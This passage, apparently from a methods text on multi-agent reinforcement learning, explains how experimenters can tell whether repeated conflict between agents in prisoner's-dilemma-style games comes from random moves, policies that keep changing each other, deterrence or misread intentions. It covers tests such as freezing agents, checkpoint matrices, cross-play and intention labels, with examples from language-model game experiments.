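| Echo | Conflicts come and go | Peace | Conflicts come and go | Peace |
| Co-adaptation cycle | Conflicts come and go | The cycle continues, unless it needs exploratory moves | The agents stay in the saved phase, apart from random moves | The agents stay in the saved phase |
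| Punishment that deters | Same as echo | Same as echo | Same as echo | Same as echo |
| Misperception spiral | Conflicts come and go | Conflict only if a misreading or a precaution starts it | Same as echo, if the agents still update their estimates of each other | Conflict only if a misreading or a precaution starts it |

The experimenter should turn learning off, leave exploration on, and run the agents from two checkpoints, one saved during a peaceful phase and one during a conflict. Leaving both on only repeats the original conditions, under which every explanation predicts conflict. Two tit-for-tat players at ε = 0.1 both cooperate in 25 per cent of rounds from either checkpoint, because their policies are the same in both. Two memoryless Q-learners both cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds from the peaceful checkpoint but in 0.25 per cent from the conflict checkpoint, because without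 learning they stay in the phase in which they were saved. The sign of a co-adaptation cycle is therefore that the agents stop changing phase when learning is off, which may leave them in permanent conflict.

When learning is on and exploration is off, an echo and some co-adaptation cycles look alike. In the earlier example of memoryless learners, A's exploratory defection left both agents preferring to defect. If exploration stops then, they defect together once, return to cooperation and never leave it, because nothing raises the value of defecting any more. Gradient learners in matching pennies, however, would keep cycling because they don't need random moves to do so.

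The runs cannot distinguish an echo from punishment that deters, because both are fixed replies to a defection. The experimenter has to check whether an agent gains by deviating, as the pricing audit did. The prediction for a misperception spiral depends on where the agent stores its estimate of its partner. If the estimate is in a memory that the agent updates during play, it keeps updating after the policy is frozen. If training adjusts the estimate, freezing the policy stops those updates too, and the result looks like a co-adaptation cycle. The experimenter should therefore list everything that "learning off" disables.

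As in a twin simulation, the experimenter should use the same random numbers in all four runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) compared two policies in an economic simulation on 22 shared seeds and found that their outcomes usually correlated above 0.9. If both outcomes vary equally, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance of the difference to a tenth of what it would be with independent seeds. Sharing random numbers will help less with chaotic learners, because their runs soon diverge anyway.

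### Freezing one agent

A co-adaptation cycle needs two changing policies. If A is frozen, B's learning problem stops changing, so B's policy should settle.

Suppose A is a memoryless learner at ε = 0.1, frozen while it prefers to cooperate. B earns 2.85 points a round by cooperating and 3.85 by defecting, so it learns to defect and its policy settles. B then averages 3.8 points a round and A averages 0.2. If A is frozen while it prefers to defect, B also learns to defect. The cycle ends in both cases, but neither result is peaceful, so the experimenter should record whether B's policy settles as well as how much the agents cooperate.

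Between tit-for-tat players, by contrast, freezing A changes nothing at first, and random defections still set off repeated retaliation. B may later learn to forgive, so the rounds just after the freeze matter most. The test is worth repeating with B frozen and A learning. If an agent keeps switching against a frozen partner, it isn't responding to changes in the partner's policy. The agent's learning rate may be so high that a few unlucky rounds reverse its preference.

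An experimenter can also pair the learner with a partner that changes its policy on a fixed schedule. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), one agent switched between a cooperative and a defecting policy while the other estimated how cooperative it was. The estimates were less accurate when the switches came quickly, because the learner needed several episodes to notice each one. Since the scripted partner never reacts to the learner, this test measures only the learner's delay. The delay also makes co-adaptation harder to distinguish from misperception, because the learner is acting on a false estimate, although the error is only about what its partner does.

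### Slowing the learning down

In the equations for memoryless Q-learners, one unit of time equals 1/α rounds, so a phase that depends on gradual changes in the values takes ten times as many rounds at a tenth of the learning rate. Suppose a conflict has lowered both agents' value of defecting to 2, while their value of cooperating is 2.85. With ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0, exploratory defections raise the value of defecting towards 3.85, and it passes the value of cooperating after about 12.3 units of time. The peaceful phase therefore lasts about 123 rounds at α = 0.1 and 1,230 at α = 0.01.

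When two players follow tit-for-tat, they echo each other's moves in a two-round cycle. At an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, each player repeats its own move from two rounds earlier 90.5 per cent of the time, whatever the learning rate, as long as both still follow tit-for-tat.

*Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports the predicted change in populations of 10,000 Q-learners playing the snowdrift game. In this game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Cooperation surged at regular intervals, which became shorter as the learning rate rose. More exploration also shortened the intervals, and a higher discount lengthened them, so an experimenter should change one setting at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma run that the paper plots, cooperation simply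 decayed.

But some learning cycles don't lengthen when learning slows. For example, two identical memoryless learners can hover where their two values are almost tied, again with ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0. In the averaged equations, each round of mutual defection lowers the value of defecting by about 1.61α, and each peaceful round raises it by about 0.05α. Because α cancels out, about 32 peaceful rounds separate one mutual defection from the next at any learning rate. An unchanged rhythm is therefore only weak evidence against a learning cycle, though a rhythm that lengthens in proportion as learning slows is good evidence for one.

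Changing the learning rate can also lead the agents to different policies, as happened to the slow learners in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is clearest in the first few cycles after the checkpoint.

### Hiding the partner's moves

An agent can't retaliate without information about what its partner did. To test for retaliation in frozen policies, the experimenter can replace the partner's last move in each agent's input. If two tit-for-tat players at ε = 0.1 are always told "the other cooperated", mutual cooperation rises from 25 to 90 per cent. Memoryless learners have no such input, so the replacement doesn't change their cycle.

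If the players use tit-for-tat, shuffling the record would be a poor substitute. Each player would then respond to what is effectively a coin toss, but they would still cooperate together in 25 per cent of rounds, so the experimenter might conclude that the hidden moves didn't matter. Only the timing of moves would change, with the share that match the player's own move two rounds earlier falling from 90.5 to 50 per cent.

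Payoffs can reveal the hidden move. An agent that cooperated and received 0 points must have faced a defector, so the experimenter also has to remove the last payoff from the agent's input, even if the learning rule still uses it. A neural network may also respond oddly to inputs that were absent from its training, which is a reason to replace the hidden values with ones that were common in training.

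Hiding the agents' moves from each other throughout training instead tests whether the conflict can arise without retaliation. In the snowdrift experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each learner's state was its own last action, and the population still oscillated, so the surges can't have been replies to defections that the learners had observed. The result may not hold for agents that do see each other's moves, because they may learn to use them.

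### Playing saved versions against each other

If the policies cycle, old versions of each agent should resemble later ones. The experimenter can look for this with a checkpoint matrix, in which every saved version of A plays every saved version of B with both frozen.

Suppose two memoryless learners repeatedly cycle through mutual cooperation, a phase in which A defects alone, and mutual defection. The experimenter saves both agents once in each phase over two cycles. The numbers below are A's points per round with exploration off, with each version's preferred move in brackets.

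| | B1 (C) | B2 (C) | B3 (D) | B4 (C) | B5 (C) | B6 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (C) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A2 (D) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A3 (D) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A4 (C) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A5 (D) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A6 (D) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the pairs that met in training. Because of the cycle, the last three rows match the first three, and the last three columns match the first three columns. If both agents had drifted from cooperation to defection and stayed there, the early rows would not reappear later. If the agents had kept one rule throughout, as in an echo, every cell would hold the same number.

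The reverse doesn't hold, because a mixture of tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation would also produce a 3 in every cell when no agent defects by accident. For agents with memory, the experimenter should therefore recompute the matrix with exploration on, or with a forced defection at the start.

Researchers who evolve competing robots used similar tables in the 1990s. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes one kind that shows each generation's results against earlier opponents and another, the master tournament, that adds results against later ones. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to self-play in repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 100 saved versions from each training method.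 A program that trained only against its current self beat its immediate predecessors but alternated between winning and losing against versions further away in time. A program that trained against its whole history beat most earlier versions and lost to later ones, as expected when a program improves steadily.

They played 30 matches per cell, so the standard error is about nine percentage points for evenly matched opponents. Only broad bands in such a matrix are informative, because single cells are too noisy. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which studies simulated badminton, uses 200 rallies per cell, which reduces the error to about 3.5 points.

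Adding up each version's wins hides a cycle. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) criticizes the master tournament for counting how many opponents a strategy beats without recording which ones. In a ring of three, like those among the Core War champions, each version beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three have the same total.

The role each agent plays can also affect who wins. *ToriLLE* (2018) reports on 46 saved agents for a fighting game, where each pair played twice with the roles swapped. For a large share of the pairs, the winner changed with the roles. If A and B can swap roles, the experimenter should test both arrangements before interpreting a reversal as a cycle.

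The timing of the saves also matters. If an experimenter saves the agents exactly once per cycle, every save catches the same phase and the matrix shows no change. Saving at uneven intervals avoids this. Saving only near the end of training can also mislead. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analysed 888 policies from the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, and found that cyclic relations were most common midway through training.

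### Partners from other training runs

A related matrix compares separate training runs instead of moments within one run. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to measure how closely agents fit the partners they trained with, and called the effect joint policy correlation. They repeated an experiment with different random seeds, then let player 1 from every run play with player 2 from every run. If D is the average joint reward of pairs that trained together and O the average for all other pairs, the proportional loss is

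(D − O) / D.

In a game of laser tag on a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2 per cent. On the largest of three maps, where the agents saw less of their surroundings, the loss was 71.7 per cent. In an apple-gathering game the loss was 0.3 per cent, presumably because those agents didn't need to coordinate. When each agent trained against a mixture of policies, the loss on the small laser tag map fell to 5.5 per cent.

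Later researchers call such rematching cross-play and use it mainly for agents that must cooperate with strangers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five training runs did almost equally well with partners from their own run and from other runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested 176 policies from 22 implementations and found that they coordinated equally well within and across implementations. One implementation produced three noticeably weaker policies, and the paper warns that these could have made the whole implementation look poor if every seed had played all the others.

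Joint policy correlation is a poor detector of feuds in the game used here. The two players' points add up to 6, 4 or 2, so each cooperative move adds 2 to the joint total. If the agents have no memory, changing partners doesn't change their moves, and the average total stays the same. The loss from changing partners is therefore zero even if every run is cycling, just as it is for pairs that always defect. A large loss shows that the policies depend on their partners, as rematching showed for the pricing agents, but that dependence can come from a shared convention as easily as from a chase.

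### Averages that hide a cycle

Suppose each training run alternates between 100 rounds of mutual cooperation and 100 of mutual defection, and the runs start at random points in this cycle. The average cooperation rate across many runs is then close to 50 per cent in every round. A reader who saw only this flat average would think that the agents had settled on a mixture of cooperation and defection.

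It is better to measure how long each period of peace and each conflict lasts within a run, then average those lengths. Goll and colleagues faced a similar problem. Some of their runs ended nearer to mutual cooperation and others nearer to mutual defection, and a single average would have shown a course that neither kind followed, so they averaged the two groups separately.

Lining up the runs at the start of a conflict also brings the pattern back, but random records would show a dip too if they were lined up at their dips. The timing of the next conflict is better evidence. For two tit-for-tat players at ε = 0.1, peaceful spells average 10.3 rounds with a standard deviation of 9.7, so the timing is almost unpredictable. Much more regular spacing suggests a cycle, but irregular spacing doesn't rule one out, because some memoryless learners cycle chaotically.

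Researchers who test only the final checkpoint see only the phase the agents are in when training ends. If the agents are at peace for 70 per cent of each cycle, three independent runs will all end in peace with a probability of 0.7³, or 34 per cent, and the researchers would then mistakenly report stable cooperation. Training for more than one cycle and testing many checkpoints along the way prevents this mistake. Goll and colleagues recommend tracking all the stored values as well as the policy, since a slow drift in one of them can give warning of a switch.

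When only rewards are available, change-point detection can help date a shift. These methods look for the point where the statistics of a sequence change. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents on a communication task and changed the reward rule at episode 20,000. Their detector smooths the rewards and compares how much the smoothed value has moved recently with how much it moved earlier.

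| Method | Average delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 251 | 11 |
| Smoothed rewards only | 104 | 298 |
| Raw rewards | 18,424, in the one run of three that detected the change | 0 |

With a delay of 251 episodes, the full detector would miss the turns of a cycle that lasts only 200 episodes. The study used only three seeds per scenario and imposed a single change from outside, so the detector's accuracy on policies that keep changing each other is unknown. An experimenter who has the whole log can at least look at the rewards before and after a suspected change, which a detector running during training can't do.

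However, rewards do not reliably distinguish an echo from a policy shift. When two tit-for-tat players fall into alternating defection, their average reward drops from 3 points to 2 although neither policy has changed. If the experimenter has saved versions of the agents, it is safer to apply the detector to each version's replies to the four possible outcomes of a round, because those replies change only when the policy does.

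### Where a frozen policy came from

Freezing the agents shows what sustains a conflict at that moment, which may differ from what produced it. For example, an experimenter could save copies of two learners at a point in the cycle Galla studied when both favour tit-for-tat, then switch learning off and have them play that rule with ε = 0.1. Random defections would set off echoes of retaliation, and the conflict would continue for as long as the test ran. It would no longer depend on learning, but the agents learned to retaliate while adapting to each other's changing policies.

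To look for the origin of the retaliation, the experimenter can go back through the checkpoints, force one defection in each, and find the first version that retaliates. The experimenter can then resume training many times from the version before it, freezing the partner in some runs. If the agent learns to retaliate only when its partner is also learning, co-adaptation helped produce the retaliation. If it also learns to retaliate against a frozen partner, a changing partner wasn't necessary. If even the earliest version retaliates, the behavior may come from the starting values, as it did for the two agents that shared a Q-table.

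## What would then show that an agent misread the other's intentions?

Suppose two agents defect in every round, whether or not exploration and learning are on. No random move started this conflict and no change of policy sustains it, but both agents may be judging each other correctly, because defecting is the right reply to a constant defector. So ruling out echoes and co-adaptation cycles is not evidence of misreading.

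The evidence must show that the agent has an estimate of the other's intentions, that the estimate is wrong, and that correcting it changes the agent's behaviour. Tit-for-tat fails the first condition because it copies the other's last move without estimating anything. If the two constant defectors had models of each other, they would fail the second, because each would be right to expect the other to defect. An agent fails the third if its network learned to predict the partner's next move as a side task but the prediction doesn't affect its own moves.

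To judge whether an agent's estimate is wrong, the experimenter has to know what the other agent intends. In a single round, a program's intention is the move its policy prescribed, which a log with exploration flags records. Over a longer period, the relevant intention is whether it would cooperate with a reliable cooperator. To test this, the experimenter can freeze B's policy, force A to cooperate for 20 rounds and see whether B takes advantage. The test should start from a history without defections, because a grim-trigger player that has already seen a defection looks like a constant defector. The spiral model concerns these longer-term intentions, since its two states mistake each other's aims.

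### A program that separates accidents from changes of policy

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that meets the first condition. The program, called Derived Belief Strategy, models the other player with four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. The model starts as tit-for-tat, and the program updates it during the match, giving recent rounds more weight.

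If the other player responds to the same outcome in the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as a fixed rule. When a later move breaks the rule, the program keeps the rule but starts counting violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the best version, the program treats the other player's behaviour as having changed. Until then, it searches ahead for the moves that would score best against its existing model of the other player.

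Suppose A uses this program and B uses tit-for-tat. After a long period of cooperation, B defects by accident. A counts one violation and cooperates again. B copies A's cooperation and follows the rule the next time it applies, so the count returns to zero and the accident causes no retaliation.

A loses points by waiting if B's policy really has changed. If B switches to constant defection and A keeps cooperating for five rounds, A earns nothing in those rounds, whereas tit-for-tat would have earned 4 points by defecting from the second round on. But at ε = 0.1, a single accidental defection lowers the combined score of two tit-for-tat players by 20 points on average.

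Au and Nau entered nine versions of the program in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs. Matches lasted 200 rounds, and each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. In 84 per cent of matches, a given player could be expected to have at least one pair of errors in consecutive rounds, so the program waits for more than one or two violations. The best version came third. The two programs above it were each helped by a team of other programs that lowered their own scores to raise their leader's.

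The table compares the best version with two simpler rules. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. The percentages cover only matches against the 105 programs that did not belong to such teams, while the scores cover all opponents.

| Program | Both cooperated | It cooperated and the opponent defected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived Belief Strategy | 54% | 15% | 408.0 |
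| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 388.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 388.2 |

The Derived Belief Strategy maintained cooperation as often as tit-for-two-tats but lost fewer rounds to defectors. One would expect this advantage from a strategy that tells accidents apart from real changes, though some of it may come from the program's searching ahead.

The program's estimates can still be wrong. Au and Nau point out that a "hypocrite", which mostly plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation, could exploit it. Each of those defections looks like an accident, and the hypocrite's return to cooperation resets the count. The model may also be too simple for the other player's rule. In an example from the related chapter *Is it Accidental or Intentional* (Au and Nau, 2006), a tit-for-two-tats player appears to cooperate at random, two times in three, after rounds in which it alone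 cooperated. Its rule is deterministic but depends on the previous two rounds, while the model covers only one.

Another error arises because the tournament's players never learned that their own moves had flipped. Suppose A means to cooperate but defects by accident, and B retaliates. A's record shows an unprovoked defection by B, so A's program treats it as an accident and cooperates, which ends the dispute. A has mistaken B's retaliation for an accident, but the mistake causes no conflict, and correcting it would not change A's next move.

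The program meets the first condition only in a limited sense. Its model predicts what the other player will do, and Au and Nau call this a belief, but the model does not represent what the other player wants. If A starts defecting after a run of accidents, the experimenter can still compare A's model with B's actual policy, correct the false entries and see whether A cooperates again.

### The same moves with different information

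The decisive treatment changes only the information an agent receives about a defection. The experimenter freezes both policies, forces B to defect in a chosen round and continues the game several times from the same saved state. A receives a label marking the defection as accidental in some runs, a label marking it as deliberate in others, and no label in the rest. The moves up to that point are identical, so any systematic difference in A's reply comes from the label.

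| Explanation | A's reply when the label marks an accident | A's reply when the label marks a deliberate defection | A's reply without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Retaliates | Retaliates | Retaliates |
| Co-adaptation cycle | Whatever its current policy prescribes | The same | The same |
| Punishment that deters | May forgive, since punishing accidents deters little | Retaliates | Retaliates |
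| Misreading | Forgives | Retaliates | Retaliates, because it wrongly takes the defection as deliberate |

A tit-for-tat player with ε = 0.1 answers a defection with defection 95 per cent of the time, however that defection is labelled. If both players instead copied each other's intended moves, they would always mean to cooperate, and both would do so in 90 per cent of rounds, up from 25 per cent. Hiding the partner's moves also gave 90 per cent, but only by removing all retaliation, whereas players who respond to intentions still punish deliberate defection.

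The last two rows of the table are hard to tell apart. Suppose half of B's unlabelled defections are deliberate, A's estimate is also one half, and A retaliates because ignoring them would invite more. If A then forgives a defection that is labelled an accident, A was uncertain about B's intentions but had not misread them. If only one in twenty defections were deliberate and A's estimate was still one half, A would have misread B. The experimenter therefore has to test whether the label changes A's response and also compare A's estimates, over many defections, with the share logged as deliberate.

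A lack of response to the label means little unless the agent can use the label. An ordinary Q-learner with four rows cannot represent it. Adding rows for it after training doesn't help, because they would hold only starting values, and the agent's response would be as uninformative as a price war from an untrained row. One solution is to train the agents with truthful labels in a random half of matches and no labels in the rest. Before the main test, the experimenter should confirm that the label affects the agents' moves in at least some situations.

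Even then, a Q-learner could learn "after an accident, cooperate" as one more row of its table. It would pass the label test but fail the first condition, because it would not have estimated anyone's intentions.

### What people do when they can see intentions

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tried a similar treatment with people. After each round, the match continued with probability 7/8. In two groups, each intended move had a 1/8 chance of flipping. One of these groups saw both the partner's intended move and the actual move, while the other saw only the actual move. A third group played without errors. The table shows how often participants cooperated in their last four matches.

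| Benefit to the partner relative to the cost of cooperating | Intentions hidden | Intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When a partner's intention and move differed, 82 per cent of participants' next choices matched the intention. But in the game with the smaller benefit, the researchers estimated that about 15 per cent of participants used a rule that counted an accidental defection against the partner.

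The rise in cooperation doesn't show that participants without the information had misread their partners. They could have cooperated less even with accurate beliefs, because with the smaller benefit and hidden intentions, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. The groups also built up different histories in separate matches, whereas software agents can be given exactly the same history under each label.

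The label should come from the experimenter, because the partner has a reason to lie. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players in a noisy game could announce their intended moves. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high but lowered it when those returns were low.

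An apology can be convincing if it fits earlier behaviour. Au and Nau took their idea from a British officer's story from the First World War, in which a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise for a salvo and blamed the Prussian artillery. They argue that the British believed him because the German infantry had shown that they wanted to keep the peace.

### Language models make random moves too

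A large language model plays the game by reading the rules and history as text and writing its next move. In experiments, its weights usually stay fixed during the match, so it does no reinforcement learning, and no exploration rule overrides its choices. But it can still make stray moves and change its behaviour.

The stray moves come from sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the program uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model that answers with a single word gives "cooperate" a probability of 95 per cent after mutual cooperation. It defects in 5 per cent of such rounds at temperature 1, in about 0.3 per cent at 0.5, and never at 0. As with other random policies, no flag can separate accidental defections from intended ones.

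Models can depart from simple rules quite often. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often models departed from the nearest standard rule in ten-round games. The rates ranged from 7.3 per cent of rounds to 21.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 20.7 per cent. If two win-stay lose-shift players slipped in 20 per cent of rounds, they would both cooperate only 45 per cent of the time. But the paper warns that random slips are a coarse way to describe these departures. A model may be following a rule outside the standard set, or changing its rule during the match.

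A language model with fixed weights can still change its rule because the history in its prompt grows every round. Two prompts may end with the same outcome but contain different earlier rounds, and the model may answer them differently. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy during a match. Fixing the weights therefore does not freeze the policy in the sense of the two-by-two test of learning and exploration.

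An experimenter can separate the effect of sampling from the effect of context by repeating prompts. If a model cooperates in 93 of 100 answers to the same prompt, the other seven show the effect of sampling. If changing only the older rounds lowers cooperation to 60 answers, the difference comes mostly from the context. The way the prompt presents the history may also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a test that keeps the game the same but varies the memory format, the wording of the instructions and the model's assigned persona, with 30 runs per condition. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar ten-round game with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

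*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) avoids both exploration noise and changing policies during play. Language models write strategies in advance, and the researchers convert them into ordinary code for 1,000-round matches. In some matches, each move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. The researchers can read the code to see whether a strategy estimates anything about its opponent.

### Telling GPT-4 that the other player makes mistakes

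*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the accident-information treatment. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the one defection. The temperature was 0, so sampling noise can't explain this result.

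*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), a preprint, reports that GPT-4 returned to cooperation from round 3 when the prompt added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This looks like a misreading that better information corrected, but GPT-4's original refusal to cooperate needn't have come from mistrust. In another test, the researchers told it, accurately, that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 exploited this by defecting in all ten rounds. That is the most profitable reply to such a player, since each defection earns 10 points instead of 8.

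The notice about mistakes also describes the other player in general rather than labeling a particular move, and GPT-4 may have taken it as a hint that the experimenter wanted forgiveness. A cleaner test would use two prompts that differ only in whether the first-round defection is described as "accidental" or "deliberate". Another prompt could mention mistakes in an unrelated task, to test whether any mention of mistakes encourages forgiveness.

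GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its harshness was not typical even of older models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games against opponents with various rates of defection, in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when defections were rare. Their forgiveness doesn't show that they thought the defections were accidents, because a model that nearly always cooperates would forgive them too.

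### Do stated reasons reveal beliefs?

Unlike a Q-table, a language model can write down its estimate of the other player. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action and chose its own. One model wrote that its opponent's mismatched signals meant either deception or poor impulse control, and that "we should assume the former".

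The simulation also included accidents, in which a more aggressive action replaced the one a model had chosen. These happened with a small probability, and only the model whose action was replaced knew. An experimenter could make this a decisive test of misreading by also running each accident with the opponent informed. The forecasts would show whether the opponent had expected further aggression and whether learning of the accident changed that expectation.

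The simulation's memory system could affect such a test. Older events fade from a model's record, except when an opponent has gone far beyond its stated intentions. A large accident could fall under this exception and stay in the record as a betrayal. If the model then keeps judging the opponent hostile, the cause might be Payne's memory rule rather than the model's own interpretation of events.

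A stated reason is still weak evidence of the belief behind a move. Language models learn from human writing, where accounts of conflict often mention betrayal and mistrust, so they may give such explanations regardless of what determined the move. An agent may also predict correctly without acting on the prediction. Akata and colleagues found this in a game where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 correctly predicted from round 5 that its partner would alternate between the options, but kept choosing its own favourite. It began to alternate only when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Asking for a prediction can therefore change the behaviour that experimenters want to explain, so they should leave the question out of some runs.

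An experimenter who knows the opponent's fixed rule can check whether the agent's stated estimate is true. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses 30-round games in which a reasoning model faces opponents such as a constant cooperator, a constant defector and a random player. Any claim about the opponent in the model's reasoning can be compared with the opponent's actual rule.

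To test whether the model's written estimate of the other agent's intentions affects its move, the experimenter can edit the estimate and let the model continue. Suppose a model's reasoning includes a sentence describing a defection as deliberate, and the model retaliates in 80 of 100 continuations. When the experimenter replaces that sentence with one describing the defection as an accident, retaliation falls to 30. After an equally long edit about something irrelevant, it is 78. This shows that the written estimate affects the move. If the defection was an accident according to the log, and the model wrote the original sentence without prompting, the case for misreading is strong. If retaliation had stayed near 80 after the first edit, the model's statements about hostile intent would explain little about why it retaliated.
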